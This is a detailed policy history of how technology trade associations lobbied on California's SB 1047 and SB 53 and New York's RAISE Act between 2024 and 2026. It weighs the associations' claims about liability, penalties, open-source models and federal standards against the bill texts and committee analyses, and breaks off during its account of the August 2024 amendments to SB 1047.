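# How trade associations responded to frontier AI safety bills in California and New York, 2024 to 2026

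## The associations, the three bills and how a trade group takes a position

A trade association is an organization that companies pay to represent their shared interests, mainly to governments. Between 2024 and 2026, several of these associations lobbied on two California bills and one New York bill about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The bills identify these models mainly by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The first California bill would have made developers liable for harm, while the other two bills rely mostly on publishing and reporting requirements.

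The disclosure approach has spread, so it is also an open question in other states whether associations oppose a disclosure law less strongly than a law about harm. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report by John Bailey, counts California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted frontier laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### The three bills

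SB 1047, by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required safety protocols before training and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

SB 53, Wiener's next bill, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

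New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires large developers to document their safety practices and report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the legislature amended it in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### The associations

TechNet describes itself as a national, bipartisan network of technology chief executives. On its *Our Story* page in August 2026, it claimed members from startups to the largest firms. The page listed ten offices, including one in Sacramento but none in Albany. TechNet had listed an Albany office in early 2021, according to Tech Oversight's *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), a dossier on lobbying against a federal child-safety bill. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group hostile to the large platforms, and its California branch later registered support for SB 53, so its characterizations should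 be discounted somewhat, but its copies of membership pages are more useful.

TechNet's money comes largely from its members. AssociationExecs' directory entry *TechNet* lists revenue of about $15.8 million for 2024, with membership dues and "supplemental dues" among the sources, and classes the group as a 501(c)(6), the federal tax category for business leagues. Individual companies' payments are harder to establish. Tech Oversight's *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023) reports that Amazon gave at least $10,000 in 2022, but the actual amount may be much higher.

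Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta were all TechNet members in January 2022, according to Tech Oversight's check of the membership page. Executives of Google and Amazon sat on TechNet's executive council in June 2026. The specialist AI laboratories joined later than these companies. TechNet's notices welcoming OpenAI and Anthropic are undated, but TechNet's *Member Announcements* runs from newest to oldest and lists both below Cohere, a developer of AI models for businesses. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) reported Cohere's arrival on October 1, 2024, two days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so OpenAI and Anthropic had joined by then. The order of the notices does not show whether either company was a member when TechNet wrote its letters on that bill.

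According to Axios, growing companies want groups like TechNet for support and to fight off bills they dislike. But membership does not commit a company to the association's view. Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53 in 2025 while TechNet was asking for changes to it. A TechNet letter is evidence of what its staff and members could settle on, but weak evidence of what any single member wanted.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), founded in 1972, is older and broader. It describes itself as an international, not-for-profit body for communications and technology firms. It runs a State Policy Center and a litigation center that challenges laws in court, so it can keep opposing a bill after a governor signs it. In January 2021, CCIA's home page listed Amazon, Facebook and Google, which now build frontier models, among its members. That list predates all three bills and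 can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic joined later.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google employee, launched Chamber of Progress in March 2021, as Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) reported. The group calls itself center-left, and corporate partners fund it. Tech Oversight names Amazon, Facebook and Google among its founders. Press reports that Currier collected on a copyright blog list Amazon, Apple and Meta as members in June 2024. Others in the collection list Google and the image-generator company Midjourney as past or current backers, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as current ones. The group states at the foot of its press release *Tech agrees to internal and external testing prior to releasing AI systems* that partners have no vote on its positions and no veto over them. A group can follow that rule and still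 depend on its partners' money.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a national federation that represents companies in every industry, along with state and local chambers, and is funded by their dues and contributions. It does not publish a full list of members. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) is a separate organization with members across the state's economy. It collects dues and also sells employers products that help them comply with employment law. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which David Packard of Hewlett-Packard founded in 1978, represents large employers in the region, including technology firms. In all three groups, frontier developers are at most a small part of the membership, and many more members buy or adapt AI systems than train them.

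Tech:NYC represents New York City's technology companies. The investor Fred Wilson, the AOL chief executive Tim Armstrong and Julie Samuels founded it in 2016, with AOL, Bloomberg L.P. and Wilson's firm Union Square Ventures as founding companies. Samuels, its director, also sat on the first board of Chamber of Progress, an example of how groups that sign the same coalition letter can be connected.

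### Liability, care and disclosure

Lobbyists and legislators use "liability" loosely, and much of the argument over these bills depends on what they mean by it. A developer can face three kinds of legal exposure.

Liability for harm begins with an injury, such as a death or loss of property. A court then decides whether the developer's model contributed enough that the developer must pay, and the amount can grow with the damage. Ordinary negligence law allows such suits even without an AI statute, though it is uncertain how courts would treat a model that a stranger misused.

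A duty of care before release requires the developer to test the model, take reasonable measures against foreseeable dangers, and hold the model back if the remaining risk is unreasonable. An attorney general may be able to enforce this duty before any accident. After an accident, a court can use it as a standard for judging the developer's choices. Companies dislike it mainly because "reasonable" is a matter of judgment, and a judge or jury may decide it years later, knowing that a disaster followed.

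A fine for failing to publish or report depends on much simpler facts. It turns on whether the developer posted the required document and whether it reported the incident in time, and it can apply even if no one was hurt.

Suppose someone uses a released model to help make a chemical weapon that kills 60 people. Under a liability rule, the victims' families or the state sue, and the outcome depends on how much the model contributed. Under a duty of care, the question is whether the developer did enough before release. Under SB 53, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if more deaths are imminent. A developer that had published an honest framework, followed it and reported on time would owe no penalty under SB 53, though it might still owe damages in an ordinary lawsuit. Failing to publish a framework could lead to a fine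 even if no one was harmed.

All three bills nonetheless carry money penalties. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared them in an analysis of SB 53 in September 2025, when the RAISE Act was still waiting for Hochul's decision:

| Bill | What the penalty attaches to | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Death or bodily harm, damage to or theft of property, or an imminent risk to public safety | 10% of the cost of the computation used in training; 30% for repeat offenses |
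| SB 53 | Failing to publish or transmit a required document, to report an incident, or to follow the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Violating its transparency requirements | $10 million; $30 million for repeat offenses |

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. At that cost, its maximum fines of 10 and 30 percent came to $10 million and $30 million, the same as New York's maximums. So for the least expensive models SB 1047 covered, the New York bill, which its supporters presented as a transparency measure, carried the same fines as the bill that Newsom had vetoed. SB 1047's penalties would have risen with the cost of the model, to $100 million for a first offense on a billion-dollar training run, while New York's stayed flat. SB 53, California's second bill, has a much lower maximum of $1 million.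 Its strictest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which that fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. An earlier version of SB 53 had set the maximum at $10 million.

The bills also overlap in what triggers a penalty. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, so it regulates conduct, though through rules the developer writes. The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it also barred the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That is a duty of care, although the rest of the bill dealt with documents and reports. A "liability bill" and a "transparency bill" do differ, but the difference lies in the size of the penalty and what triggers it.

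Associations have applied the word "liability" to bills across this whole range, so a bill's penalty clause is a safer basis for classifying it than its opponents' letters. In March 2024 Chamber of Progress (2024) used the phrase "third-party, after-the-fact liability" to attack SB 1047's requirement that developers assess a model's safety before training it. In June 2025 CCIA (2025) told New York legislators that the RAISE Act would hold developers liable for what third parties did with their models. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet complained that SB 53, which had the smallest fine and the narrowest trigger, carried a $1 million penalty for "a possible paperwork error".

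### Taking a position in Sacramento

A group that wants to stop or change a California bill writes to the committee that will hear it and states its position in standard terms. "Oppose" means the group wants the bill to fail. "Oppose unless amended" means it opposes the bill as written and names the changes that would end its opposition. Before the hearing, committee staff write an analysis that explains the bill, quotes letters from both sides and lists the organizations that registered a position. Staff write a new analysis at each stage, so a reader can follow a group's position over the life of the bill.

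In their September 2025 analysis of SB 53, staff listed five organizations under "Opposition", including Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. They listed CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, under "Oppose Unless Amended". They listed more than fifty names in support. The U.S. Chamber and Tech:NYC did not appear on either side.

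The staff also quoted at length from a joint letter by CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet. The three groups thanked Wiener for earlier amendments and asked for further changes, including at least 60 days for companies to correct a violation before facing a penalty (a "right to cure"), enforcement aimed at material failures, and a clear statement that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated firms have substantially modified.

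These lists have limits as evidence. The staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only the week before. The lists also give a one-line objection the same weight as a detailed letter. A group listed as "oppose unless amended" may be one clause away from neutrality or may have demands the bill's author could never accept, and only the letters show which.

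Much of the decisive bargaining is less well documented. A bill that would cost the state more than a modest sum goes to the appropriations committee of each house, which places it on the "suspense file". Each committee decides hundreds of these bills in a single hearing in May and another in August. The chair announces which bills advance, which advance with amendments and which are held, usually without discussion. Because a bill can die there without any legislator publicly voting against its substance, the weeks before the hearing are valuable to lobbyists.

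If both houses pass the bill, opponents can still ask the governor to veto it. He has about a month to sign or veto bills that pass in the last days of the session, and a bill he does not act on becomes law. The legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades, so a veto in practice ends the matter for that year. A letter to a committee has to persuade several members and can propose new wording, but a veto request has to persuade only the governor, who can no longer change the text.

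### Taking a position in Albany

New York has no comparable record, because its legislative committees do not issue staff analyses that list and quote each bill's opponents. An association sends legislators a letter or a "memorandum in opposition", and anyone who wants to know who opposed a bill must collect most of these documents from the associations themselves. No official register in the state distinguishes outright opposition from opposition that a few amendments would end.

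CCIA's June 3, 2025 letter on the RAISE Act is a typical opposition letter. CCIA addressed it to the Assembly's speaker, Carl Heastie, and its minority leader, Will Barclay, and marked it "Oppose". In it, CCIA repeated the concerns of a May 12 letter it had signed with several other associations, and asked the two leaders to hold the bill that session "without a vote". The request reflects New York's legislative calendar. The regular session ends in June, the legislature passes many bills in its final days, and a bill that the leadership does not bring to the floor by then usually waits at least until January.

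After a bill passes the New York legislature in June, a second, longer round of lobbying begins. The legislature can delay sending the bill to the governor, whose time to decide starts only when it arrives. Legislators often hold contested bills for months, with the governor's agreement, while her staff hear from companies, associations, sponsors and advocates. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025, and Hochul signed it in December. Until then she could threaten a veto, which gave the sponsors a reason to accept changes and let opponents lobby a governor who had not yet committed herself.

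By that point neither side can rewrite the bill, because the governor can only sign or reject the text that both houses passed. Governors get around this with chapter amendments. The governor agrees on changes with the legislative leaders and signs the original text on that understanding, and the legislature passes the changes as a separate law early the next year. The RAISE Act text that Hochul signed in December 2025 was therefore provisional, and the legislature enacted the agreed changes in March 2026. An association that had declared its opposition in June could get much of what it wanted through these changes without filing a revised position.

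## January to early August 2024: the objections to SB 1047 as it moved through the legislature

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. By early August, when the bill reached its last Assembly committee, legislators had amended it eight times, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Trade associations sent letters throughout, and some of their claims were accurate about one version but out of date by the next, so it matters which version each letter addressed.

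### What the bill first required

The original text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. The bill defined a hazardous capability as one that made any of the following significantly easier to cause: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure,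 $500 million of damage from crimes a model committed on its own, or threats of similar severity. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it protected the model from theft and misuse, could shut it down completely, followed official guidance and industry best practice, and wrote a safety and security protocol that specified its tests and safeguards. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model and could try again to make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model only with reasonable safeguards and only if no unreasonable risk remained. A senior officer also had to certify compliance every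 year.

Developers would have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Companies that operated large computing clusters would have to check the identity, payment details and business purpose of any customer who bought enough computation to train a covered model, keep those records for seven years, and be able to shut the cluster down in an emergency. These duties would apply to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed could reach the training threshold in a little under 12 days. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the certifications, issue guidance, accredit outside auditors and charge fees to cover its costs.

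The attorney general would enforce all of this in court. A judge could award damages to people harmed, order a shutdown, and fine the developer up to 10 percent of what the model cost to develop, excluding labor, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. A judge could order a model deleted only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the original text put no such condition on fines, so in principle a developer could have owed 10 percent of its development cost over a missing document. The Frontier Model Division would also draft jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability. The associations objected to the original bill's liability for harm, its duty of care before release, and its penalties for failing to file documents.

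### Certifying a model before it exists

On March 26, Ronak Daylami of CalChamber sent the Senate Judiciary Committee a letter on behalf of CalChamber and seven other associations: CCIA, TechNet, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Association of National Advertisers, the California Manufacturers and Technology Association, the Civil Justice Association of California and the Insights Association. The associations wrote that they shared Wiener's goal of safe AI development, but their position was "oppose" rather than "oppose unless amended". CCIA (2024) posted the letter on its website.

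Their best-known argument was about the safety determination. They wrote that a developer has to train a model to test it, but could not train it before making the determination. They called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models altogether.

This misread the bill, which required a developer to decide *whether* it could make the determination and, if it could not, allowed it to train the model once its safeguards were in place. Senate Judiciary Committee staff pointed this out in their analysis for the April 2 hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and added that most developers would probably be unable to make the determination before training. Calling it impossible was also an overstatement, because a developer could make it for a model that would score lower on every relevant benchmark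 than one already known to be safe. But this would not have helped a company training the most capable model yet, which was the main case the bill addressed.

The associations still had a reasonable point about the design, since it is odd to ask a company to assess a model's dangers before building it. By June, Assembly staff agreed. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), they quoted a newer CalChamber letter with the same catch-22 passage and wrote that it explained why developers were in an impossible position. They proposed abolishing the exemption that had by then replaced the determination, so that every developer of a covered model would need safeguards and a risk assessment. The associations had persuaded the staff that the provision did not work, and the bill became stricter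 as a result.

The eight associations also warned of "potential criminal liability", which could arise only from the certification that developers had to make under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. The March 20 version of the bill, which the associations were writing about, also treated a developer that made a good-faith error as having followed the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. The letter does not mention this protection.

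Chamber of Progress went further on its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It noted that California punishes perjury with up to four years in prison, and it rejected Wiener's complaint that critics were wrong to say the bill threatened prison. It also quoted an example by Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. In the example, a hacker asks a chatbot to write a professional-sounding email and uses it to break into a wastewater plant, and the chatbot's developer is investigated for perjury. The example doesn't fit the bill well, because a capability counted as hazardous only if the disaster would be significantly harder to cause without the model, and a criminal can find other ways to get an email written. Under this clause, an executive could have gone to prison for lying in a certification, but not merely because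 someone misused the model.

### Models that other people modify

The coalition had a stronger case when it objected to making developers responsible for other people's changes to their models. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can remove the safeguards that the developer built in. Under SB 1047, a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. Before release, the developer also needed reasonable safeguards against anyone causing a critical harm with a modified copy, and it could face penalties if it had not considered that risk carefully enough.

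The associations overstated the bill's reach. They wrote that developers would have to certify that a model was "safe from any possibility" of being hazardous, but the test was whether they could *reasonably* exclude the possibility, as the letter's own quotation from the bill shows. They also wrote of "any kind of foreseeable harm", when the bill was about mass casualties and damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars. They complained that the bill "scopes in" any fine-tuning by customers and users, but the original text's definition of a developer excluded end users and companies that build applications on someone else's model. Those companies might have had fewer models to build on, but the bill gave them no new duties.

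In a reply focused on these companies, Wiener said that the vast majority of AI startups, and all application developers, "would have zero new duties". This addressed the complaint about customers but not the question of how the original developer could vouch for versions it had never seen.

The Assembly committee's staff examined that question in June and also found it difficult. Under the version of the bill they were considering, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result. Below that threshold, which was almost a third of the computation that made a model covered, the original developer stayed responsible. Staff compared the threshold with leaked figures on OpenAI's GPT-4, which they warned might be unreliable. According to the leak, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.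 OpenAI's documentation indicated that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training text, so people could change a model's behavior a great deal while staying far below the threshold.

Staff wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety over such a range. They still left the responsibility where it was, and proposed letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold from 2027. Of the associations' objections, this was probably the one most clearly right about the technology, and the spring amendments did little to address it.

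The coalition proposed that liability "should rest with the user who intended to do harm". California law was already stricter on developers than that, because the state's general negligence rule, which the Senate staff listed as existing law, has no exception for AI. Defeating SB 1047 would have spared developers the new duties and the attorney general's fines, but people could still have sued them under existing law.

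### Open-source models and the shutdown requirement

Some developers, including Meta, publish models that anyone can download and modify. People often call these models open source, though the licenses vary. The associations argued that SB 1047 would discourage developers from publishing such models, mainly because of its "full shutdown" requirement.

The original definition was open to this complaint because it didn't specify whose computers it covered. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". If that person was the developer, Meta would have to be able to shut down only the copies on its own machines, but if it was anyone, Meta would also have to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, which it cannot do. The coalition adopted the broader reading and wrote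 that developers would have to build the shutdown capability into the models themselves.

In the spring, legislators tried to address the objection to the bill's shutdown requirement by excluding models obtained under certain kinds of license. CalChamber replied that the exclusion was hard to interpret and did not go far enough. The Assembly committee's staff acknowledged that the requirement had been "a source of constant consternation" among open-source developers. In June the committee made the clearest concession to any objection in the March letter, rewriting the requirement to cover only the developer's own training runs, the model itself, and derivatives that the developer controlled. Staff wrote that people who downloaded a model would not find a kill switch in it that they could not remove.

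The associations also argued that incident reporting was incompatible with open source, because a developer would have to monitor all use of its model. The bill did not require this. The 72-hour reporting period began when the developer learned of an incident, or learned facts that gave it good reason to believe one had happened. The associations were right that the definition of an incident was vague. It included "unsafe behavior" by a model without explaining what that meant. By June the bill covered only incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

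The March letter did not cite another clause in the original bill that would have better supported the coalition's case. The clause would have required developers to keep reevaluating their safeguards, as reasonably necessary to ensure that users could not "remove or bypass" them. No developer can ensure that for a model that people run on their own computers, so a company that read the clause cautiously might have kept its models private.

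Meta made the open-source argument itself. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, Meta vice president Rob Sherman wrote that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". This is a better argument than the claim that the bill regulated small companies directly, because a startup with no legal duties could still lose a free model it depended on. How likely that was depended on how Meta would have responded to the law, and Meta had an interest in making the risk sound serious.

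### Computing power as a measure of danger

The coalition argued that the 10^26 threshold, like any fixed number, would be obsolete within a year. It also objected to the clause meant to solve this problem, which covered models that performed as well as a model above the threshold, arguing that nobody could tell which models the clause included.

The Senate staff agreed with the complaint about the similar-performance clause. They asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, and reported that Wiener had promised to make the definition clearer. By June the bill had dropped the clause and covered a new model only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The Frontier Model Division could change the operations threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the cost threshold.

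The associations' other complaint was that the bill equated size with risk, when a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. That is true of some models, since a small system trained on data about pathogens might be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. But size in SB 1047 only triggered the duty to assess a model, and the original bill exempted a developer from most duties if the assessment came out well. Wiener explained the threshold by saying that the largest models of the time had used about 10^25 operations and early safety tests had shown warning signs, so testing became prudent for substantially larger models. Taken at face value, the associations' objection was a reason to cover more developers. They wanted the state to regulate high-risk uses of AI instead, which would have shifted attention from the companies that train models to those that use them.

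In June the Assembly staff admitted that the bill's 10^26 compute threshold was a guess that might miss dangerous models or cover harmless ones. The European Union had already chosen a lower threshold, 10^25, for its own law. Staff used this uncertainty to justify letting the Frontier Model Division update the threshold. The associations had objected to the division in March because they expected its standards to conflict with federal ones. That objection was hard to reconcile with their complaint that the threshold would go out of date, since someone would need the authority to change it.

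### Federal standards

The March letter opened and closed with the claim that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. After the bill passed the Judiciary Committee, CalChamber (2024) made the same argument to its own readers under the heading "Federal Issue".

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to notify the government when they trained them and to share their safety test results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, was working on guidelines. The associations argued that California's own standards would confuse developers without making anyone much safer, and that the state should let federal officials finish first. They conceded that SB 1047 partly aligned with the order's goals.

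SB 1047 overlapped considerably with federal policy. It used the same threshold as the executive order and listed NIST's guidance first among the guidance that developers had to follow. The Senate staff also pointed out that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release and protect them from theft. Several of these companies belonged to associations that were now calling similar requirements unworkable. A company can consistently make a voluntary promise and oppose a law with fines attached, but the promises weaken the claim that the safeguards themselves were infeasible.

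Wiener replied that joint action by the White House and Congress was in doubt, and that California therefore had "an indispensable role to play". The federal rules the associations asked California to wait for did prove less secure than their letter suggested. NIST's guidelines were voluntary, and the executive order depended on whoever was president. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The associations could still reasonably worry that fifty states would write fifty different standards, partly because the bill let the Frontier Model Division issue its own guidance.

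The federal argument also depended little on the requirements in SB 1047, because an association could make it against any state AI law, including one that only made companies publish documents.

### Chamber of Progress and the startup argument

Chamber of Progress had written to the same committee two weeks earlier, on March 11. It opened by claiming that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation", and it did not mention federal standards. It objected, as the coalition later would, that a developer could not know a model's capabilities before training it. Its tone was much harsher than the coalition's, and it dismissed the dangers the bill addressed as "speculative fiction" with "no basis in reality".

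The Senate staff replied that this contradicted the public statements of people who ran AI companies. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Google was one of Chamber of Progress's backers. The staff also quoted support for SB 1047 from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two researchers whose work led to modern AI. These views don't prove that the risks are real, but they are evidence that prominent people in the field took them seriously.

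Chamber of Progress also made a more original argument, that the bill would discourage startups from training their own models. Most of the bill's duties fell on whoever trained a new covered model, while models derived from an existing one were largely exempt. The group concluded that the bill favored "the largest incumbent AI models" and everything built on them.

Chamber of Progress's accusation that the bill favored incumbents had some merit. The duty to assess a model before training came too late for models that companies had already trained, while a newcomer trying to overtake the incumbents would have to comply from the start. In June, the Assembly staff found a related flaw. The bill's definition of a derivative model included an unmodified copy, so a developer could train a model, copy it onto other machines and claim that the copy was exempt. The committee closed this loophole,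 which would also have helped the incumbents.

But the incumbents' next models would have been covered too. Most startups build on existing models, and they could have kept doing so without any new duties. Encode Justice, a youth organization and one of the bill's three official sponsors, wrote that training a covered model would cost $100 million or more and that the bill "doesn't burden smaller AI startups". Another sponsor, Economic Security California Action, argued that the bill would help startups because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and SB 1047 would make such companies publish their prices and treat customers fairly. Neither Chamber of Progress nor the CalChamber coalition mentioned the pricing rules in its March letter.

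Chamber of Progress praised one part of the bill, CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. This suggests that its concern for newcomers was at least partly sincere.

Its campaign page later added a constitutional objection. The group argued that code is speech, so a law requiring approval before a developer could create a model would unconstitutionally restrain speech. It cited two Supreme Court cases, one on indecent material on the internet and one on violent video games, but neither settles whether training a model is speech. The bill did not require state approval before training, although it prohibited training when the risk was unreasonable.

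### What changed in the May letter

In April, legislators replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption" (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024, an amended text from that month). Developers no longer had to ask whether a model was safe enough to be exempt from the main duties, but they could do so if they wanted the exemption.

The bill then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which voted 7–0 on May 6 to put it on the suspense file and set a hearing for May 16, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. On May 8 the coalition sent the committee a letter, posted by SIIA (2024). The letter had ten signatories, including two new ones, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the California Land Title Association, which represents the title insurance industry. The position was still "oppose", and much of the text was the same as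 in March.

In the main addition, the associations argued that the new exemption was "a distinction without a difference". They wrote that its definition mirrored the old one, and that a developer without an exemption had the same duties as a developer who had been unable to make the old determination. This was largely correct, but it undermined their March argument by acknowledging that a developer who could not certify a model's safety had a way to proceed. The May letter omits the catch-22 passage, though CalChamber was using a version of it again by the time the Assembly staff wrote their analysis in June.

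The associations acknowledged that other amendments were more substantive. The attorney general could now choose whether to sue after finding a violation, instead of having to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to suspect one. But the bill now expressly allowed punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. Developers also had to set up a way for employees to report violations anonymously and send them monthly updates, and the associations complained that the bill did not say when the updates could stop. They concluded that none of the changes addressed their concerns and that some made matters worse, which was clearly true of punitive damages.

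Several of the letter's new arguments suited a committee concerned with state finances. The coalition put the cost to the state at "tens of millions of dollars" in a difficult budget year, including the expense of CalCompute. It also warned that AI companies might take their investment, and the resulting tax revenue, elsewhere, but did not estimate how many would leave. Whether SB 1047 applied to a company did not obviously depend on where the company had its offices, so the incentive to move may have been weaker than the coalition implied.

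In a new passage, the associations asked that developers be allowed to keep their safety documentation themselves, arguing that a state office holding sensitive information could be a security risk. They had already objected to the incident reports in March. Although they attacked the bill mainly for its liability rules, they also opposed some of the reporting duties that a disclosure law would need.

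The arguments had little effect in the Senate. The committee advanced the bill, and the full Senate passed it later in May by 32 votes to 1.

### June to early August

In the Assembly, the bill became narrower in some ways and stricter in others. The Privacy Committee's amendments also required developers to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor starting in 2028. In the spring, the Future of Life Institute, an organization that works on catastrophic risks, had asked the Senate to consider mandatory audits. The amendments also made it clearer that developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The earlier text required them to "refrain" from doing so, which staff thought might mean only that they had to try. The committee's analysis called the requirements "not onerous" and basic risk assessment the "bare minimum" for the industry.

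On August 6, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024), which represents investors who fund startups, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. NVCA began by citing the more than 4,200 AI startups in California that had raised $159 billion since 2020, and the over 850 that had raised $31 billion in 2024 alone. It warned that small teams would struggle with the cost of compliance and might leave the state, and that even a few departures could hurt a state budget that relied heavily on capital gains taxes.

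The figures support Wiener's case. An equal division of the $159 billion would give each startup about $38 million, well below the $100 million that a company would have to spend on computation alone before the bill applied. The money was not divided equally, and a few heavily funded companies probably received much of it, but those companies are not the small teams the letter described. The letter also never mentioned the $100 million minimum.

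Most of NVCA's legal points followed the coalition's spring letters closely, sometimes almost word for word, so some were out of date. NVCA's letter quoted the requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which was no longer in the bill by June. It also listed a kill switch among the penalties for failing to certify a model, although the ability to shut a model down was one of the developer's duties. NVCA's own contribution was its account of the money at stake for California's economy.

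On August 9, CalChamber also told its readers that SB 1047 required developers to make a positive safety determination before training. Legislators had dropped that requirement in April, and the June amendments had abolished the exemption that replaced it. CalChamber had staff working on the bill and is unlikely to have missed these changes. Whatever the reason for the error, readers who relied on CalChamber would not have known that legislators had removed the provision the coalition had attacked most vividly.

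The same article relied on critics from outside the trade associations. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had written in *Fortune* that the bill would harm universities and small companies by discouraging open-source development. Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had written to Wiener that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy and that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist. Academic researchers at the University of California, Stanford and the University of Southern California had signed a statement against the bill. Li's fear that programs developers had downloaded might be deleted was harder to justify after the June amendments limited shutdowns to copies under the developer's control. Lofgren's complaint about missing guidance still applied, because the bill continued to tell developers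 to consider standards that NIST and others had yet to write.

These critics mattered because they were not obviously speaking for companies the bill would regulate, so a Democratic governor could find it easier to agree with Lofgren or Li than with CalChamber. The Assembly Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file that week, and the committee's decision later in August led to the next round of amendments.

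## August and September 2024: concessions, veto requests and Newsom's veto of SB 1047

The Assembly Appropriations Committee released SB 1047 from its suspense file on August 15, 2024, with amendments that Wiener had drafted after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. The full Assembly then had until August 31 to pass the bill (Waters, 2024, *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*). The amendments addressed several objections the associations had raised since March, but CalChamber's coalition and Chamber of Progress continued to oppose the bill, and business groups soon sent Newsom three veto requests.

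### What the August amendments changed

Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* listed the changes for the bill's supporters. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and had an interest in presenting the concessions as generous, but the bill's text mostly supports his account. The July 3 version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the final text that the California Legislature passed at the end of August differ on every point he listed as a major concession, though some of the differences are smaller than they sound.

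The July version of the bill still required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and Chamber of Progress based its warnings about prison on that clause. The final text, which doesn't mention perjury, replaced the certification with a "statement of compliance" that the chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign and send to the attorney general. Calvin wrote that the bill now created no new criminal liability and that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would apply.

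Legislators removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office, from the bill, along with its power to charge fees and its job of drafting jury instructions. They gave three of its tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. They also expanded the Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the division, from five members to nine, and the agency's rules would have needed the board's approval. The rules for auditors would have been binding, whereas the division could only have issued guidance.

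The July text required developers to have a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks. The final text instead required "reasonable care", which Calvin described as the most common standard in existing tort law. The change was modest, because the July text had already defined reasonable assurance as less than full or practical certainty. The final text also listed factors for courts to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer that followed a good protocol could still lose in court.

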